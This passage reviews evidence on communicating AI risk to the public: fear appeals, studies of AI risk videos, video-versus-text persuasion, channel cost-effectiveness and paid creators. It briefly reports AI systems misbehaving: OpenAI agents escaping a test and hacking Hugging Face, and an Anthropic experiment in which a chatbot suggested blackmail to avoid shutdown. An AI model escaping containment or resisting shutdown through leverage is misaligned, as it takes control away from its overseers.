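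Many researchers nonetheless think fear can backfire when people see no way to avoid the danger. According to a popular theory, frightened people try to deal with the danger if they believe they can do something effective, and otherwise try to deal with their fear. People who are dealing with their fear may lose interest, forget the message, deny that the threat is serious or turn on the person who delivered it. *Appeal to fear in health care* traces descriptions of these reactions to research by Janis and Feshbach in 1953.

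There is some evidence that frightening messages can put people off. Witte and Allen's 2000 review, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that people were most defensive when a message was very frightening and gave them little reason to think they could avert the danger. *Reactions to threatening health messages* cites a later analysis in which threats changed behaviour only when people felt able to respond. Otherwise, threats seemed to make behaviour slightly worse, but this effect was not statistically significant, and the analysis covered very few experiments.

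The best test of what a message should say about the solution is *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), which combined 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people. It distinguished telling people that the recommended step works, for example that a vaccine is the best protection against tetanus, from telling them that the step is easy, for example that anyone can choose a secure password. Fear appeals had more influence on what people did or intended to do when the message said the step worked. Saying that it was easy made no clear difference.

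Some of the messages cast doubt on the recommended step, but this did not make them measurably less effective. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that hopeless messages backfire. People may well feel defensive after such a message, as Witte and Allen found, but still be no less likely to act than if they had never seen it.

Changes in attitude don't always lead to changes in behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured whether people got vaccinated, and the fear appeal made no difference.

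It is risky to apply any of this directly to AI. A tetanus vaccine protects the person who gets it, but signing a petition can't protect someone from a misaligned AI system unless many others sign too and a government responds. Campaigners may therefore find it harder to say honestly that the recommended step works. The closest evidence on AI is Johanna's experiment, in which describing efforts to reduce the risk made no clear difference to support for a federal regulator. But those were other people's efforts, and she did not test a message that told readers what they could do themselves. Hoes and Gilardi gave some participants the chance to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their main article doesn't report how many signed after reading about extinction.

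### Has the 2025 result aged?

Newer tests suggest that a real example makes catastrophe more believable. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to rate a script as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script based its case for catastrophic risk on warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

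For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious says the story had a "sizable persuasive effect", and that people stopped seeing talk of future dangers as scaremongering. This fits the idea that people had lacked a point of reference. Participants also brought up *Terminator* and other films. Trippenbach and colleagues had worried that such associations would make the danger seem like fantasy, but they did not seem to do so here.

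The evidence is weak, though. Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor the scores, and it compared different groups of people in different months. It also changed other parts of the script, for example by replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. The new script acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have helped by itself. Both scripts started with present problems such as jobs and harm to children before turning to catastrophe, so Engagious did not test extinction as an opening message.

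In July, participants supported the six policies on offer whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners who only want support for regulation may not need to convince people that extinction is likely. Mentioning extreme risks doesn't seem to lose them much support either. In *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The description of the standards mentioned preventing AI from making bioweapons or escaping human control. But no voters saw a version without those words, so we can't tell from the poll whether that wording helped. The alternative was also unattractive because it left all the responsibility with users.

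Jobs still look like a strong theme in 2026. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) summarises experiments on more than 1,000 political videos from January 2025 to March 2026. Videos that attacked corporations and billionaires over AI raised support for the Democrats more than videos on other topics did. One of these videos claimed that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and promised a new job to anyone who lost theirs. This result supports the case for talking about jobs, but the experiments measured support for a party and did not compare these videos with warnings of extinction.

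The October 2025 ranking may well have changed since the Hugging Face incident, because people now have a real event to refer to. The high prompted concern in the September 2026 polls is weak evidence on whether extinction would now rank above jobs in a direct comparison. Nobody appears to have repeated the Seismic test since the incident.

AI was also still a low priority for most voters earlier in 2026. In January, Blue Rose Research found that it ranked 29th out of 39 issues, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, compared AI to abortion when discussing the publication's early-summer poll. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it.

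## What do viewers learn and believe after watching a video?

Right after watching a short video warning about AI, people tend to estimate a higher chance of human extinction than they did before. The studies that measured this had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the videos. Experiments on other subjects suggest that a video persuades people slightly more than a transcript. There is very little evidence on whether viewers of AI risk videos can explain the argument afterwards, or whether they still believe it a few weeks later.

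### The first studies of AI risk videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce threats to human survival, made the first attempts to measure the effects of these videos. In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, it had 500 American and Dutch adults each watch or read one of ten items about the danger from AI, with 50 people per item. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) gives the main results of Alexia Georgiadis's paper on the study.

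Three of the items were videos: one of Elon Musk's warnings, one by the YouTube star PewDiePie, and a CNN clip about a warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking. The other seven were articles, four from American outlets and three from Dutch newspapers.

Before and after their item, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction in the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. They also estimated the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction in that period. Georgiadis counted an item as having raised someone's awareness if AI appeared on their list for the first time or moved up it.

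On average, 40% of participants added AI to their lists or moved it up, with results for individual items ranging from 26% to 64%. The average estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Otto also reports that the effect of videos was 4.8 points larger than that of articles. If this refers to the estimates of extinction, videos raised them by about 10 points and articles by about 5.

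The first question comes closer to measuring salience than most questions about AI risk, because it doesn't mention AI. The second time, though, people answered it just after a warning about AI, so the subject was bound to be fresh in their minds. Only about 7% had named AI beforehand, so roughly half of all participants must still have listed three other things after finishing their item. They may have understood the warning but thought that a pandemic, a nuclear war and climate change were more likely.

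The comparison between videos and articles is not fair. The Dutch participants presumably read the Dutch articles, while all three videos were in English, so some of the gap could be a difference between Dutch people and Americans. The content was also very different, since one Dutch article's title called for more ambition in the government's digital plans, while PewDiePie's video was titled "WE ARE ALL GOING TO D1E".

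The CNN clip did especially well, and readers of Otto's post disagreed about why. One credited Hawking's reputation. Another pointed out that most of the clip is an interview with James Barrat, a documentary maker who speaks well, and that an article mostly about Hawking had an unremarkable effect. Research on climate videos gives the second reader some support. *More than scientists* found that characteristics of the speaker explained over 21% of the variation in how motivated each viewer felt after different videos, while wording features such as length and vocabulary explained about 3%. Viewers found older, attractive men filmed in nature the most motivating. But we can't tell from one successful clip about AI whether the speaker, the argument or something else made it work.

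### Seven more news items

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with seven new items and 350 Americans, again 50 per item. This time it also asked participants to rate their concern about existential risk from AI on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Item | AI entered or moved up the list | Average change in estimate | Average change in concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* on how to stop AI going rogue | 52% | +8 points | +1.5 |
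| CNN, with Stuart Russell on pausing AI experiments | 48% | +9 points | +1.5 |
| CNBC, with Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 48% | +9 points | +1.3 |
| *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | 48% | +11 points | +1.3 |
| *Time*, Barten and Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | Not stated | +4 points | +1.3 |
| Fox News article on a warning from an AI "godfather" | About 30% | +4 points | +0.9 |
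| Fox News video on the White House's response | About 30% | +8 points | +0.7 |

The Observatory concluded that items from trusted outlets work better. More than 80% of participants had at least some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News surveys. The difference in effect between the Fox items and the others is probably too large to be chance, but trust is only one possible reason for it. The Fox video covered the White House's response to concerns about AI, so it may have spent less time on the concerns themselves.

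The participants came from Prolific, and the researchers do not seem to have weighted the answers. Peter Wildeford, another reader of the first study, warned that people on Prolific are unusually liberal and well educated, and that 74% voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. A warning on Fox News might work much better on the channel's own viewers.

The study's closest comparison of a video and an article from the same outlet is between the two Fox items, and neither was clearly more effective. The video raised the average estimate more, the article raised concern slightly more, and about the same share of people moved AI up their lists. The median estimate barely changed for either item. The video's 8-point rise in the average probably came mostly from a few viewers, since five people in a group of 50 could produce it by each raising their estimate by 80 points.

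Longer items tended to have more effect, but the relationship was weak for videos, and the Observatory says it would need more data to be sure. With so few items, a single clip can create or erase a pattern like this.

### How much of the rise came from the videos?

Neither study had a control group that watched something unrelated. Grace and Young's polls offer a rough check, because they also asked for an estimate twice and the average rose by only 1.3 points. Repeating the question therefore seems unlikely to produce a rise of nearly 7 points by itself.

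The demand effect is harder to rule out, particularly for a video with PewDiePie's title. The warnings were also longer and more emphatic than Grace and Young's summaries, which could have made them more persuasive and the study's purpose more obvious.

Another problem with the first study is that Georgiadis counted a fall in someone's estimate as "no effect", the same as no change. Suppose 100 people with no firm opinion give estimates before and after the video, and 40 go up slightly, 40 go down slightly and 20 stay the same. Under this rule, the video would appear to have raised awareness in 40% of them, even if the average had not moved. The averages are the better figures to use because they take falls into account.

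Samples of 50 are also too small to rank the items. The margin of error on a result of 48% is about 14 points, so the order of the top four in the second study could be due to chance. Campaigners can't use these results to choose which video to promote, though the Fox items were perhaps a poor choice for this audience.

### Does a video persuade people more than a text?

In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) tested whether video itself makes a difference by keeping the content the same. They ran two experiments with a total of 7,609 Americans. The first used 48 political adverts on subjects such as health care and the minimum wage, and the second used 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19.

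For each of three or four messages on different subjects, participants were randomly assigned to watch the clip, read a transcript that also described the important images, or get no information. They then answered separate questions about belief and agreement. For example, one clip showed Senator Bernie Sanders arguing for free public college, and participants said whether they believed he had actually said this and then whether they agreed with him.

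The table shows how much higher the video group scored than the transcript group, in standard deviations.

| What participants rated | Political adverts | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event really happened | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share it | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Interest in learning more | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The advantage in belief is about as large as the average effect of a fear appeal. With an advantage of 0.1, only about 54% of viewers would score above the average reader, which is hard to distinguish from an even split. Across the clips, the smallest difference video made to belief was larger than the largest difference it made to agreement. Age, party and political knowledge made little difference.

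If this holds for AI, people who watch a scientist warn of extinction will be more likely than people who read the same words to believe that the scientist said them, but only slightly more likely to think the scientist is right.

"Minimal" slightly understates the result, though. Compared with no message, reading the transcript moved people's agreement by 0.07 standard deviations for the adverts and 0.14 for the COVID-19 clips. Adding video's advantage over the transcript brings these to about 0.15 and 0.25. Video roughly doubled a small effect, which might matter to a campaign that reaches millions of people.

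Video's advantage over text could be smaller outside an experiment, because transcripts are dull to read and a well-written article would probably have done better. It could also be larger, because participants had to watch or read whatever they were given. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that people scrolling through social media may notice a video and skip a text. They also excluded anyone who failed a check that they could see and hear a test clip, so the results come from people who were at least willing to pay attention.

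Research on health messages is mixed on whether video works better than text. *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos*, a systematic review, cites earlier findings that video had smaller effects than text or video games, perhaps because readers have to imagine the scene and viewers do not. A Dutch trial of an online programme to prevent obesity suggests the opposite. *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention* reports that people who used the video version had a lower body mass index and ate fewer calories than the control group, while people who used the text version ate fewer calories but did not have a significantly lower body mass index. This is weaker evidence for video than it sounds, because each version was compared with the control group rather than with the other version, and one may have narrowly passed the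 threshold for significance while the other narrowly missed it.

*Let's Get Reel* (September 2026, not peer-reviewed), the most recent comparison, tested an AI-generated video about international relations against written versions. The video did not produce the strongest emotional reactions.

### A randomised trial on technology and jobs

The best-designed study of videos related to AI is about jobs rather than extinction. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) is a registered trial of whether learning a little economics changes what people believe about AI and which policies they support. Bottan and Preuss, who are at Cornell University, planned to run it with 1,500 participants from 16 to 27 June 2026.

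Each participant watches one of three educational videos. One explains how technology can substitute for human labour, so that employers need fewer people for some tasks. Another explains how technology can complement labour, making workers more productive and raising their wages. The control video explains the Coase theorem, which says that people can settle a problem such as pollution by bargaining, if bargaining costs them little. It is also a short economics lesson, but it should not particularly affect what people think about machines.

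Using two videos with opposing messages helps show why viewers' worry about their jobs changes. If both videos left people more worried than the control video did, the likely reason would be that any talk of technology and work is worrying. If one raised worry and the other lowered it, the explanations in the videos would be the more likely cause.

Bottan and Preuss also vary the questions. Half of the participants see the words "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…" before questions about the future. The comparison will show how much opinions about jobs and policy depend on whether the question mentions AI. Near the end, a random half also read that AI may increase the returns to owning things like software and data centres, and that wealthier households own most of them. Questions about inequality and taxes on capital follow.

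The trial mainly measures participants' expectations about the labour market, incomes and their own prospects, and their support for redistribution, taxes on capital and regulation of AI. Participants also write an answer in their own words and can opt in to "upskilling", which provides at least one measure of what people do. With about 500 people per video, the margin of error on the difference between two videos would be about 0.12 standard deviations. The trial should therefore detect an effect as large as that of the COVID-19 clips but might miss one as small as that of the political adverts.

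The registry lists no results yet. Good results for the jobs videos would not show that extinction videos work, because people already understand the threat to jobs from their own working lives, while a video on misalignment has to introduce an unfamiliar idea before viewers can react to it.

### Long YouTube videos and *The AI Doc*

Many people now encounter the argument for existential risk in films much longer than a news clip. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on risks from AI, runs a YouTube channel called AI in Context. The channel's first video, which has passed 10 million views, was about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes far more capable than people within a few years. In March 2026 the channel released a video on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Messinger and Floyd (2026) write in *New Video* that the first two videos left them feeling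 they were "circling around the central message" they wanted to share.

No randomised experiment on these videos appears to have been published by October 2026, so it isn't known whether viewers picked up that message. A critic commenting on 80,000 Hours' *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos* argued that the conclusions of *AI 2027* depend largely on its authors' intuitions and modelling choices, and asked whether viewers realise this by the end of the video. Researchers could easily test this by asking viewers how the forecasters arrived at their dates. A viewer who thinks the dates came straight from data has misunderstood the forecast, even if the dates turn out to be right.

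Viewers at home can also stop watching at any time. On average, they watched 29% of one of the channel's first two videos and 35% of the other, according to 80,000 Hours. An experiment that pays people to watch a whole video would measure the effect of the full argument, which most of the real audience never hears. To estimate the effect on that audience, researchers would have to let participants stop whenever they liked and include those who stopped in the results.

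The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* has no published audience study either. The 104-minute film premiered at the Sundance Film Festival and opened on 27 March 2026 (Tallerico, 2026, *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*). Tallerico thinks people need to talk about the use of AI much more often. A film could help with that without changing anyone's estimate of the danger.

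Critics disagree about what viewers would learn from *The AI Doc*. Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* accuses the film of making the most extreme pessimists look moderate to a mainstream audience. If that is fair, viewers could become more concerned but less accurately informed about what those pessimists believe. Researchers who surveyed only concern would count the film as a success and miss the misunderstanding.

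Campaigners have some reason to hope for more from documentaries. Trippenbach and colleagues name *An Inconvenient Truth*, on climate change, and *Blackfish*, on captive killer whales, among films that raised the salience of an issue. But people remember the famous successes, and many documentaries on serious subjects presumably changed very little. People who buy a ticket for a film about AI are also likely to be interested in the subject already. Researchers could avoid this selection bias by offering free tickets to a random half of a large group and surveying everyone some weeks later, including those who never used their ticket.

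### Do viewers understand the argument, and does the effect last?

The Observatory's questions could not distinguish viewers who understood the danger from viewers who were only frightened by it. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a later survey that used the same open question, in which answers such as "robots" and "computers" counted as naming AI. Someone who wrote "robots" was therefore counted as aware even if they couldn't explain how training might give a system the wrong goal.

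Unlike most researchers, Bottan and Preuss include a comprehension check after their videos. Their registration doesn't list it as an outcome, so they probably use it to confirm that people watched and followed the video.

Research on misinformation has used a stricter test: whether viewers can apply what they learned to new examples. "Prebunking" videos explain a common manipulation trick, such as emotional language, before people come across it. *Google jigsaw cambridge study prebunking disinformation research* describes five experiments in which 5,000 people watched either one of these videos or a neutral video of similar length. They then judged invented social media posts, some of which used the trick. People who had seen a prebunking video were better at spotting the trick.

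Researchers could use the same method to test whether viewers understand misalignment. They could describe a company that rewards an AI system for closing customer complaints quickly, then ask what could go wrong. A viewer who understood misalignment might answer that the system could learn to close complaints without solving them. A viewer who only picked up the video's mood might say that the system could become conscious and attack the staff.

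The same researchers also ran their videos as adverts on YouTube, in a study of about 22,000 people. When asked a question within 24 hours, viewers again did better than a control group. This test is more realistic than an online survey because nobody had agreed to watch anything, but it doesn't show whether the effect lasts longer than a day.

No study has measured how long the effect of an AI risk video lasts. Otto cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, which would leave 3.4 points of the original 6.8-point rise. That research did not use these videos, and the only follow-up on AI risk, the Slate Star Codex experiment, used essays and an unusual audience. Wittenberg and colleagues measured the difference between video and text immediately after each message and say that it could also fade.

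A follow-up would also need a control group, because opinions about AI can change quickly without any intervention. Between December 2022 and April 2023, the share of the Observatory's participants who named AI before seeing any item rose from about 6.9% to 12.3%. (The Observatory reports this as 178% growth, but it is 78%.) In the later survey of 300 people, the share was 24%. If the Observatory had surveyed its first viewers again after four months without a control group, it could have mistaken the effect of ChatGPT for a lasting effect of its videos.

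## How many people do AI risk videos reach, at what cost, and who pays?

AI in Context's video about the *AI 2027* scenario had 8.9 million views by December 2025 and cost about 11 cents per hour of viewing, though nobody has yet worked out how much a view is worth. Few AI risk channels make a profit, so most rely on charities and donors who want the public to take the danger seriously. Since 2025, some of these groups have also paid established creators to cover the subject, and groups that oppose AI regulation have paid creators to promote the industry.

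### The main channels

Robert Miles has made videos about AI safety for about ten years, for his own channel and for Computerphile, a computer science channel. He puts their total viewing time at about 144 million viewer-minutes (one viewer-minute is one person watching for one minute), or 2.4 million hours. About two thirds of that is an estimate for the Computerphile videos. He seems to have received only about $300,000 in grants.

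Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers and stories, has spent about $4.4 million, more than all the other channels in this section combined. Drew Spartz's channel, Species, had cost about $200,000 by September 2025. Half of that was the value of a year of his own time. The channel earns some money from adverts and had more than 300,000 subscribers by April 2026.

AI in Context, the 80,000 Hours channel, is the newest of the four. Its first long video presented the *AI 2027* scenario, and its second was about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". The channel published these figures in December 2025:

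| | *AI 2027* | "MechaHitler" |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Direct costs | $50,000 | $64,000 |
| Total cost, with staff time | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

Dividing hours by views gives an average of a little over nine minutes per view for both videos. The costs are approximate because they depend on how the channel values about 450 hours of staff time per video. A few months earlier, the channel had put the total cost of the *AI 2027* video at $126,000. The table's figures for the second video also work out to 42 cents per hour watched, rather than 39.

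The team expected the first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views, so its success surprised them. 80,000 Hours promoted it in a newsletter to 500,000 people, which is help a new channel wouldn't normally get. The second video did less well but still passed a million views, which suggests that the first video's success was not entirely luck. By the time the channel released its third video, the second had passed 3 million views, according to 80,000 Hours.

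80,000 Hours openly says it doesn't know how much value it got for its money. In its launch post for the second video, *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, it said it still had work to do on the value of each view and on reaching the right audience. It later guessed that an hour of watching was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. At the bottom of that range, the equivalent of one hour of reading would cost $33 for the first video and $117 for the second. 80,000 Hours says even this is towards the cheap end of what it is willing to pay in other programmes, but the range is so wide that the videos could still be worth much less than hoped.

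### Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (September 2025), Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch tried to compare the channels using a single number. Both have a stake in the subject. Chen works at Manifund, which funds AI safety videos and was considering a fellowship for creators, and Abramovitch helps decide where some of Manifund's money goes.

Their formula is:

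quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost

The first three terms give the number of viewer-minutes. The other three are weights that the person doing the calculation has to choose:

- Qa is the quality of the audience. An average human being counts as 1, and someone with more influence or a more useful career ahead of them counts for more. Abramovitch expects most audiences to score between 1 and 10.
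- Qf is the fidelity of the message, meaning how well the video gets an important idea across. An average video by Robert Miles counts as 1. If you would swap two minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, the other video scores 0.5.
- Qm is the alignment of the message with what the donor wants people to hear. It runs from 1, for exactly the right message, to −1, for the opposite.

A reader applied the first half of the formula to *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute short film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd. If the average viewer watched a third of the film, its 507,000 views come to 507,000 × 27 × ⅓, or about 4.56 million viewer-minutes. Dividing by $20,000 gives 228 viewer-minutes per dollar.

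But the $20,000 was a prize the film won, and the reader did not know whether it covered the cost. Another creator thought Shepherd had spent less than that, not counting her own time. If the film cost $40,000 including her time, the result falls to 114.

The weights can change the result even more. Suppose the film gets 0.5 for fidelity, as AI in Context did, and 1 for alignment. It scores 456 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar with the audience weight of 4 that Abramovitch gave Rational Animations, and about 1,370 with the 12 he gave Miles. Someone who thinks people should hear the opposite of the film's warning would set alignment to −1, changing the score from 456 to −456.

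Abramovitch gave Miles the high weight because of an informal survey. He asked about 50 people to name AI safety creators, and almost everyone named Miles first. Three people told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. But he found most of the 50 in social settings around San Francisco, and he accepts that this biased the sample. It is also hard to infer from Miles's recognition within the field that his viewers are valuable, since most of them never become involved in it.

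### How solid are the results?

Abramovitch concluded that good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. For comparison, he calculated that a dollar would buy about 10 viewer-minutes if spent on paying people the average global income to watch videos, and about 8 if spent on YouTube or Super Bowl adverts. He raised the Super Bowl figure to 24 because its audience is mostly American.

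The comparison favours the channels because he multiplied their minutes by quality weights but left the paid viewers and the YouTube adverts unweighted. AI in Context's figures allow a fairer comparison. Before any weighting, the *AI 2027* video got about 525 viewer-minutes per dollar and the second video about 144. Both are still far above 8, so successful videos are probably cheaper than advertising. But as one reader pointed out, anyone judging whether new channels are worth funding would also have to count the ones that failed.

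In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, creators pointed out large errors in the data. Abramovitch had estimated Miles's total at 31.6 million viewer-minutes for $1 million. Miles replied that his channel alone had 46.4 million, that the estimate left out Computerphile, and that he had received less than a third of the money. He calculated that his cost-effectiveness was 12 to 15 times higher than reported. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include the value of years of unpaid work. That is reasonable, but no similar argument justifies the viewing figures.

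Michael Trazzi, who posts clips from AI interviews on TikTok, had a similar complaint. His corrections raised his result from 18 per dollar to 389. Abramovitch accepted the longer viewing time but not the lower cost, because he counted every creator's unpaid work as a cost. With Abramovitch's cost of $26,000, the result is 160 per dollar. Abramovitch also gave the clips an overall quality weight of about 0.1, while Trazzi thought it should be 1, so their results would differ about tenfold even if they agreed on viewing time and cost.

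The ranking also depends on the unit. A reader using the uncorrected data ranked the channels by views per dollar instead of viewer-minutes, and Trazzi's clips came first by a wide margin. When he combined the two measures with a geometric mean, AI in Context came first and the clips fell to fifth. Viewer-minutes give someone's hundredth minute on AI risk the same weight as their first, and views give a ten-second clip the same weight as a documentary. The right measure is presumably somewhere in between. Abramovitch concedes that value rises a little more slowly than viewing time, but he would still rather have 5 or 6 million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes.

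### Exposure, bought views and what people do next

The most basic objection is that people can watch a video without learning from it. A reader who makes interactive training videos said a more accurate title for the analysis would ask about the cost per view. YouTube reports how long people watched, but not whether they understood anything or changed their minds. Another reader compared viewer-minutes to the number of bed nets a charity hands out, when donors want to know how many cases of malaria it prevented.

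Abramovitch replied that viewer-minutes are an imperfect proxy for engagement and that he hoped to do better later. That is fair for a first attempt, but the few studies of how AI risk videos affect beliefs are too weak to show how much difference a minute of viewing makes.

The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory proposed instead counting the people whose minds had changed. He estimated that his group's media work had convinced about 1.8 million people that AI is an existential risk. To get this figure, he applied a 22% "conversion rate" from the group's surveys to the estimated audience of its articles. He based the audience estimate mostly on circulation figures, which he admits may be too high, and many people who buy a newspaper never read a particular article in it. The survey participants were also paid to take part.

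Organisations can also buy views. Before AI in Context, 80,000 Hours made a ten-minute video on the risks of AI, which got 1.1 million views but only 500 likes and 50 comments. That is about one like per 2,200 views, compared with one per 24 for the *AI 2027* video. A reader found this suspicious, and 80,000 Hours confirmed that it had run a lot of adverts.

80,000 Hours replied that far fewer people would have seen the video without advertising, and that relying on YouTube's recommendations would have pushed it towards popular and exciting topics. It also said that viewers, including those who came from adverts on YouTube, watched 58.7% of the video on average, though the figure was much lower on other advertising platforms. If that is right, likes are a poor guide to how much people watched. Chen also defended advertising, arguing that a donor can sensibly pay to distribute a video as well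 as to make it, but he agreed that people who click on an advert are usually less interested than people who choose a video.

Bought views cause a worse problem when watch time is unknown. For creators who sent no data, Abramovitch assumed that each viewer saw 33% of the video, so each view of a 90-minute podcast counts as about 30 minutes. He also estimated that a 15-second view bought through YouTube ads costs about 3 cents. A podcast that bought its whole audience that way would appear to get 1,000 viewer-minutes per dollar, but the real figure would be about 8.

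Other readers thought what viewers did afterwards was more important. The best example is a video by Siliconversations, a small YouTube channel, that urged people to email their political representatives about AI. Trazzi says it led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one email for every 40 views. A collaboration between Rational Animations and ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against superintelligence, led to far fewer emails even though Rational Animations is a much bigger channel. The whole Siliconversations video was about sending an email, which probably explains most of the difference.

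Donors would therefore be more likely to fund Siliconversations if they counted emails rather than viewer-minutes. But the email count is also an imperfect measure of a video's effect. Some people may have sent more than one email, and the count does not show whether any politician took notice. It also leaves out other effects, such as a viewer changing career five years later. Spartz argues that longer videos are better at getting people to act, and points out that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times more per view for them than for short clips. Another commenter thought that hardly anyone acts after a single video of any length, and that short clips are useful because they lead the platform to recommend more on the same subject.

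### Paying creators who already have an audience

Building a channel takes years, so some campaign groups now pay people who already have viewers. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post report that the Philadelphia Inquirer carried in April 2026, gives figures for one such group, ControlAI. The videos on ControlAI's own channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A paid collaboration with another YouTube channel got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science series SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, says there is a "massive awareness gap" and that people get their information from new media.

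The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a programme for digital creators that it started in 2025. According to the application form, the institute plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship trains experienced creators for eight weeks. Most of the dozen or so fellows who finished that spring were new to AI safety, and they included former climate campaigners and someone who had made videos about books.

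During the fellowship, 60% of a creator's content has to be about the effects of AI on society. The rule doesn't require a particular conclusion, and content about job losses counts as well as content about catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly covers AI and work for an audience that is about 70% women and includes many people in East Africa and the African diaspora. Still, a follower who sees a creator suddenly devote most of their videos to AI could reasonably assume that the creator had become interested in it.

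### Education or persuasion?

The channels do not claim to be neutral. *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, the post that launched the channel, says the channel aims to "inform, entertain, and energize". Its third video explains the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but also interviews people with other views, including a former AI adviser to Donald Trump, and the presenters say where they disagree with the book. A teacher could do all of that, but the channel also worked harder on telling viewers what to do next and built a web page to help them do it, which is closer to campaigning.

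Chen and Abramovitch's formula is more clearly a measure of persuasion. A donor using it who wants AI development to slow down would give a negative score to an excellent lecture on why it should speed up, however much viewers learned. The formula is sensible for campaigners deciding how to spend their money, but it would not suit a school choosing textbooks.

The goals of educating and persuading viewers can conflict, as one of Spartz's titles shows. He made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views.

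The new title had some basis in the research, and it brought the same explanation to millions of people who would otherwise have missed it. But many more people see a title than watch the video, and some of them probably thought that an AI system had killed someone. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese commentary on who profits from anxiety about AI, complains that headlines and short videos about the blackmail experiment left out that the researchers had deliberately closed off the model's legitimate options before it chose blackmail. A viewer who learned about the blackmail but not the set-up would be more worried without understanding the danger any better.

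Critics object to the whole campaign. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump accuse AI safety campaigners of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, whose early investors included two of the movement's most influential donors. These critics have an interest too, since they want fewer restrictions on the industry, and Sacks has started his own political fund.

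Sacks's claim about public opinion is also untested. Americans became more negative about AI between 2025 and 2026, while these videos were spreading, but they also became more worried about their jobs.

Merve Hickok's criticism is harder to dismiss as self-interest. She runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, which promotes fairness and accountability in AI, and she thinks that funding for both camps has polarised the field. In her view, politicians now treat AI safety as a cause to embrace or resist, while AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Surveys of the public can't settle whether she is right, or whether talk of extinction distracts politicians.

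The sponsors and their allies reply that the danger is real and that people have a right to hear about it. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute points to the range of people who signed its declaration of priorities for AI, from Steve Bannon to Ralph Nader. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, denies that campaigners raise the alarm to help AI companies, and worries that too many of them are reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies.

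Sponsored creators don't always agree with their sponsors. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode sponsored by ControlAI, said he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us, and that he wants viewers to hear a variety of views. His personal channel has carried unpaid interviews with critics of AI hype and with an author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His views and these interviews make it less likely that he was reading out someone else's opinions, but ControlAI still had influence because it helped to decide that SciShow would cover the subject at all.

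### Who tells viewers about the money?

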